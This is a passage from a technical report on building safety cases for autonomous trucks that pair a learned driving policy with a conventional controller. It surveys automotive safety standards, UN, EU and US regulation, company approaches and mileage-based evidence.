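According to Pathare, the split makes it easier to integrate established control methods. A truck already has anti-lock brakes and stability control, which manufacturers have tested for decades. If the tactical layer only sends set-points, engineers can leave these functions unchanged and reuse the evidence for them.

Some of that evidence is useful for the controller claim. The US air brake standard requires a typical loaded tractor to stop from 60 mph within 250 feet (76 m), an average deceleration of 4.7 m/s². That is close to the 5 m/s² assumed earlier for a dry road. However, the test uses a high-friction surface, brakes that are not hot and a trailer whose own brakes are off, so it does not establish how well a complete tractor-trailer can brake at the bottom of a long descent.

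This benefit comes from separating the acceleration command from the actuators, not from separating the policy from the cruise control. A single network that outputs an acceleration could use the same brakes and stability control, as the learned speed controller in Albeaik and colleagues' road test did when it requested a deceleration from Volvo's software.

Existing evidence may also assume that a person is driving. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, rates each hazard by its severity, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation and whether the driver could control the outcome. The rating, called an automotive safety integrity level, runs from A to D, with D the strictest. A fault that could kill someone and arises in everyday driving is rated B if almost every driver could control it, but D if many could not. Without a driver, engineers generally have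 to rate it D. A truck whose brake system was adequate with a person as backup may therefore need a second, independent one.

### Retraining without starting again

A proof that the controller is safe for every possible command remains valid after the policy is retrained. Engineers can also keep the brake tests, but they need new evidence for the learned policy and for the whole vehicle. Results from the old policy may not hold for the new one, because a small change in the network can alter its choices in situations that nobody tested.

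Repeating the tests is quick in simulation. The 950,000 simulated drives needed to match the Michigan crash rate amount to 31,000 hours of driving, which takes about three hours with 1,000 copies of the simulator running at ten times real speed. Ten real trucks that each cover 160,000 km a year would need 16 months to drive the same distance, and the company would probably have changed the software again by then.

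A new policy can also violate the controller's assumptions even if all its commands are valid. On a diesel truck, much of the kinetic energy lost in slowing down may become heat in the friction brakes. A policy that repeatedly closes up on slow vehicles and drops back could heat the brakes until they no longer deliver the deceleration that the proof assumes. The safety case therefore needs a limit on how often the policy may cause braking, or a brake-temperature signal that makes the controller keep a longer gap.

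### Tracing a failure to one layer

Separating tactical decisions from low-level control makes some failures easy to assign to a layer. If the policy keeps its set-points constant and the truck hits the vehicle ahead, investigators can start with the controller, the brakes and the measured gap. If the truck steers into a car beside the trailer, they can start with the lane-change request and the filter that allowed it.

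Investigators need a record of what passed between the layers, and that record is small. The cost study's policy receives 111 numbers a second, and logging five controller values ten times a second adds another 50. At four bytes per number, the total is about 21 MB for a nine-hour day. With a single-layer agent, investigators could record the same inputs and the final command, but they would have no intermediate set-point to help explain that command.

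Other failures can occur even when the policy and the controller both do what their designers intended. For example, the truck may move in close behind a slower car and crash when that car makes an emergency stop. Investigators can assign the fault only if a contract specifies the gap required before a lane change.

A current investigation of automated cars describes crashes by the cars' outward behavior. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's review of US regulation, reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into the company Avride in May after crashes in Texas. NHTSA linked the crashes to how the cars changed lanes and responded to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead and to stationary objects partly blocking the lane. In a two-layer truck, poor lane changes would first suggest a fault in the policy. A crash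 with an object partly blocking the lane is harder to attribute to a layer, because the sensors may have placed the object outside the lane, in which case both layers acted correctly on wrong information.

### Sound parts in an unsound combination

Two layers can each behave reasonably and still produce a dangerous pattern together. Suppose the policy responds to dense traffic by choosing the 3 s time gap, and the IDM opens a gap of 65 m. Cars move into the space, and the IDM brakes hard for each one and then opens the gap again, so more cars move in. Engineers have to test the layers together, with drivers who react to the truck, because testing the policy in well-behaved traffic or the controller behind a single lead vehicle would not reveal this pattern.

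When the policy and the filter rely on the same sensors, improving either one does not reduce the risk from cars the sensors miss. If the truck changes lanes every 10 km and the sensors miss a car in its way once in 100,000 lane changes, the truck will pull out on an undetected car once every million kilometres.

SUMO's omissions most weaken the claims about braking and the trailer, but even a simulator fitted to a real truck drifts from the truck's actual motion. If the 1 m/s speed error of Albeaik and colleagues' network grew steadily from zero over 15 s, the simulated truck would be 7.5 m out of position, a fifth of a 1.5 s gap at 25 m/s. Pathare leaves to future work using data from real trucks for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded driving instead of by trial and error.

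### What the standards require of learned parts

Five documents cover most of this ground. None of them requires or forbids a split between learned and model-based layers.

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) deals with malfunctions, such as a processor that fails or software that does not meet its specification. It was not written with neural networks in mind, and many of its software methods assume that engineers can trace each requirement to a piece of code. It lets engineers divide a strict requirement between parts. Two independent parts developed to level B can together satisfy a level D requirement, but each must be able to meet the requirement alone. The policy and the IDM do not qualify, since they do different jobs.

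A better use of the standard is to give the policy no credit for preventing collisions. The controller must then meet the whole level D requirement for following, and the lane-change filter must meet it for changing lanes. Engineers can develop the policy under ordinary quality management if they show that it cannot interfere with the other parts, for example by overloading a shared processor. This is the strongest argument for the split, but it depends on a filter that works. The gap filter in the truck studies could not meet the requirement, because it can let the truck steer into a car beside its trailer. The arrangement also exempts only the tactical network from level D. The controller and filter still need the output of perception, which now relies heavily on neural networks too.

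**ISO 21448** (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. An example is a policy that pulls out in front of a car doing 55 m/s because it never encountered that speed in training. Engineers have to find the conditions that trigger such behaviour, reduce the risk from the known conditions, and argue that few unknown ones remain. Random tests alone are weak support for that last argument, as Prebet and colleagues' search showed.

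**ISO/PAS 8800** (2024) extends both approaches to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the learned part, the quality of its data, an argument that its remaining errors are acceptable, and monitoring in use. A reinforcement-learning policy generates its own data by driving in a simulator, so evidence about data quality would have to cover the simulated traffic and the reward. If lead vehicles seldom brake hard in the simulator, hard braking will be underrepresented in the training data.

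**ISO/TS 5083** (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of complete automated driving systems at SAE levels 3 and 4. **UL 4600**, an American standard whose third edition (2023) added material on trucks, focuses on the safety case. It lists topics the case must address and calls for independent assessment, but it does not set pass/fail criteria for driving performance. It also calls for companies to choose measurements that would reveal, after launch, whether a claim in the case is false. For the two-layer truck, one such measurement could be the number of lane changes the filter rejects per 1,000 km.

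### The UN and EU rules

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and that its manufacturer must show it poses no unreasonable risk. The rules also require an audited safety management system, virtual tests that meet credibility criteria, a data recorder and continuous monitoring after launch.

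The rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that the evidence must cover all tactical and operational driving tasks. A proof about the low-level controller would therefore be one part of the case, and an authority would still have to judge the lane-change decisions.

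The rules have two versions because they come under two international agreements. UN Regulation 185, under the 1958 agreement, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It covers goods vehicles of every weight, including heavy tractors. GlobalAutoRegs does not list trailers among the regulation's vehicle categories, but a manufacturer could hardly argue that a tractor drives safely without considering what it tows.

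Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News expected this within about a month of the vote. A guidance document on applying the rules, which covers the structure of a safety case, went to the forum's November session (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

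Global Technical Regulation 26, under the 1998 agreement, is the version relevant to the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory is expected to start incorporating the regulation into national law, in whole or in part, and must give written reasons if it cannot. The US delegation supported adoption, but Covington notes that the regulation has no legal force in the country until NHTSA completes its own rulemaking.

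The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Their preamble, published on EUR-Lex, calls for a safety management system, criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant scenarios and risks, checks on results from virtual tools, and reports from vehicles in use. As originally adopted, the rules cover goods transport within a predefined area or between fixed hubs, which fits a truck that shuttles between two depots.

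### Driverless trucks under US law

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and regulators can order a recall later. Those standards mostly concern equipment. When NHTSA proposed in June 2026 to stop requiring hand and foot brake controls in cars that no human will drive, it kept the stopping-distance requirements. Covington reports that the agency called whether the brakes operate appropriately in a given situation "an independent question". A truck's brakes can therefore meet every federal requirement even if its policy applies them at the wrong time.

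Regulators have been removing obstacles for driverless vehicles one at a time. A stopped truck must warn other traffic, and the rules assumed that a driver would get out and place triangles on the road. The trucking regulator FMCSA refused the developer Aurora an exemption under the previous administration but gave it a temporary waiver in January 2026. In October it granted a five-year exemption that lets driverless trucks use flashing beacons, according to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). OOIDA, an association of independent truck drivers, questioned whether the beacons are safe. That question also belongs in the safety case for a truck whose fallback action is to brake in its lane, because the safety of the fallback depends on how well the stopped truck warns other traffic.

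NHTSA also proposed in October to allow blue-green lights that show when a vehicle is driving itself (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*). Broader rules are still being planned. *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) describes a September strategy from the Department of Transportation that includes regulations for driverless trucks, freight corridors across state lines and federal safety standards. In June NHTSA had withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles. In October the agency submitted a paper to UN working sessions that lists possible chapters on the safety case, advanced testing methods and roadworks (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

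Congress has not passed a national framework. In May a House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, under which FMCSA would set safety requirements for automated commercial vehicles and could override some state rules. The bill would still require a person aboard automated vehicles that carry hazardous materials. After the November elections, attention moved to a long-term transport bill in 2027, and Davis (2026) urged lawmakers not to base that bill on the committee's text in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*.

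California long excluded heavy vehicles from its automated-driving permits. In August 2026 it issued the first permits to test autonomous heavy trucks, to Aurora and its competitor Kodiak. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that the permits came days after the Teamsters union sued to have the new rules repealed. The permits allow testing but do not approve a commercial driverless service.

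### How companies describe their systems

Companies that develop driverless trucks publish far less detail than the Chalmers group, and their descriptions do not match its design.

**Aurora** calls its approach "verifiable AI". In company blog posts, its chief scientist, Drew Bagnell, has described a system that proposes many trajectories and ranks them with learned models, while explicit rules called invariants restrict the choice. The system combines learning with rules, but divides them differently from the Chalmers truck. Aurora's published safety-case framework makes five main claims, which are that the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. These claims also cover how the company is run, and they are not divided by software layer.

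**Waabi** presents its driver as a single interpretable, verifiable end-to-end system, trained and tested largely in the company's own simulator. The Chalmers group argues against a similar approach. Readers cannot tell from the word "verifiable" in company material which properties engineers have proved, or under what assumptions.

Kodiak has described a fallback system that checks more than 1,000 safety-critical processes ten times a second and brings the truck to a safe stop if something fails. This resembles the Simplex pattern, although detecting failed components is different from checking whether a lane change is a good idea.

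Volvo Autonomous Solutions supplies a truck with duplicate steering, braking, power and computing, and has worked with Aurora and Waabi on the driving software. The software makes the decisions and the vehicle carries out its commands. This division probably lets Volvo reuse its knowledge of braking and stability, but it does not imply that the software uses reinforcement learning or sends set-points to an IDM. None of the Chalmers studies presents its design as a Volvo product.

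**Einride** operates electric trucks without cabs on selected routes, and remote operators oversee them. The company emphasises this supervision in its public descriptions but says little about which driving decisions are learned. A safety case for such a truck also needs a claim about the radio link and the operator's ability to respond in time.

Pathare writes that automated heavy vehicles are still largely limited to constrained settings, where cautious rule-based strategies dominate. Part of the industry has moved beyond this, as with Aurora's motorway service and Waabi's learned driver, though its approach differs from the academic one.

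### Trucks on the road in late 2026

Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company had driven 440,000 autonomous miles and the haulier Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 trucks equipped with Aurora's system. Aurora launched its second-generation truck in July. Roush, which builds the trucks, aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

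FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Kodiak plans to start driverless long-haul operations by the end of the year, and that Volvo and its partners have launched a service in Texas. In September Kodiak announced that its safety case for long-haul driving was 93 per cent complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). This percentage can track progress through a list of claims, but it does not measure risk. If the remaining 7 per cent included the evidence on perception, most of the other claims would still lack support.

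Aurora's mileage is only weak evidence for a safety case. Even if its 440,000 miles had been free of crashes, a fleet with the same crash rate as Michigan's heavy trucks and buses would have had a 36 per cent chance of the same record. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that Aurora's trucks crash less often would take 1.3 million miles without a crash. Showing the same for fatal crashes, which occur at a US rate of 1.3 per 100 million miles, would take about 230 million miles without one. A fleet of 1,000 trucks, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would need more than two years to cover that distance, and the result would apply only to the software used during that time.
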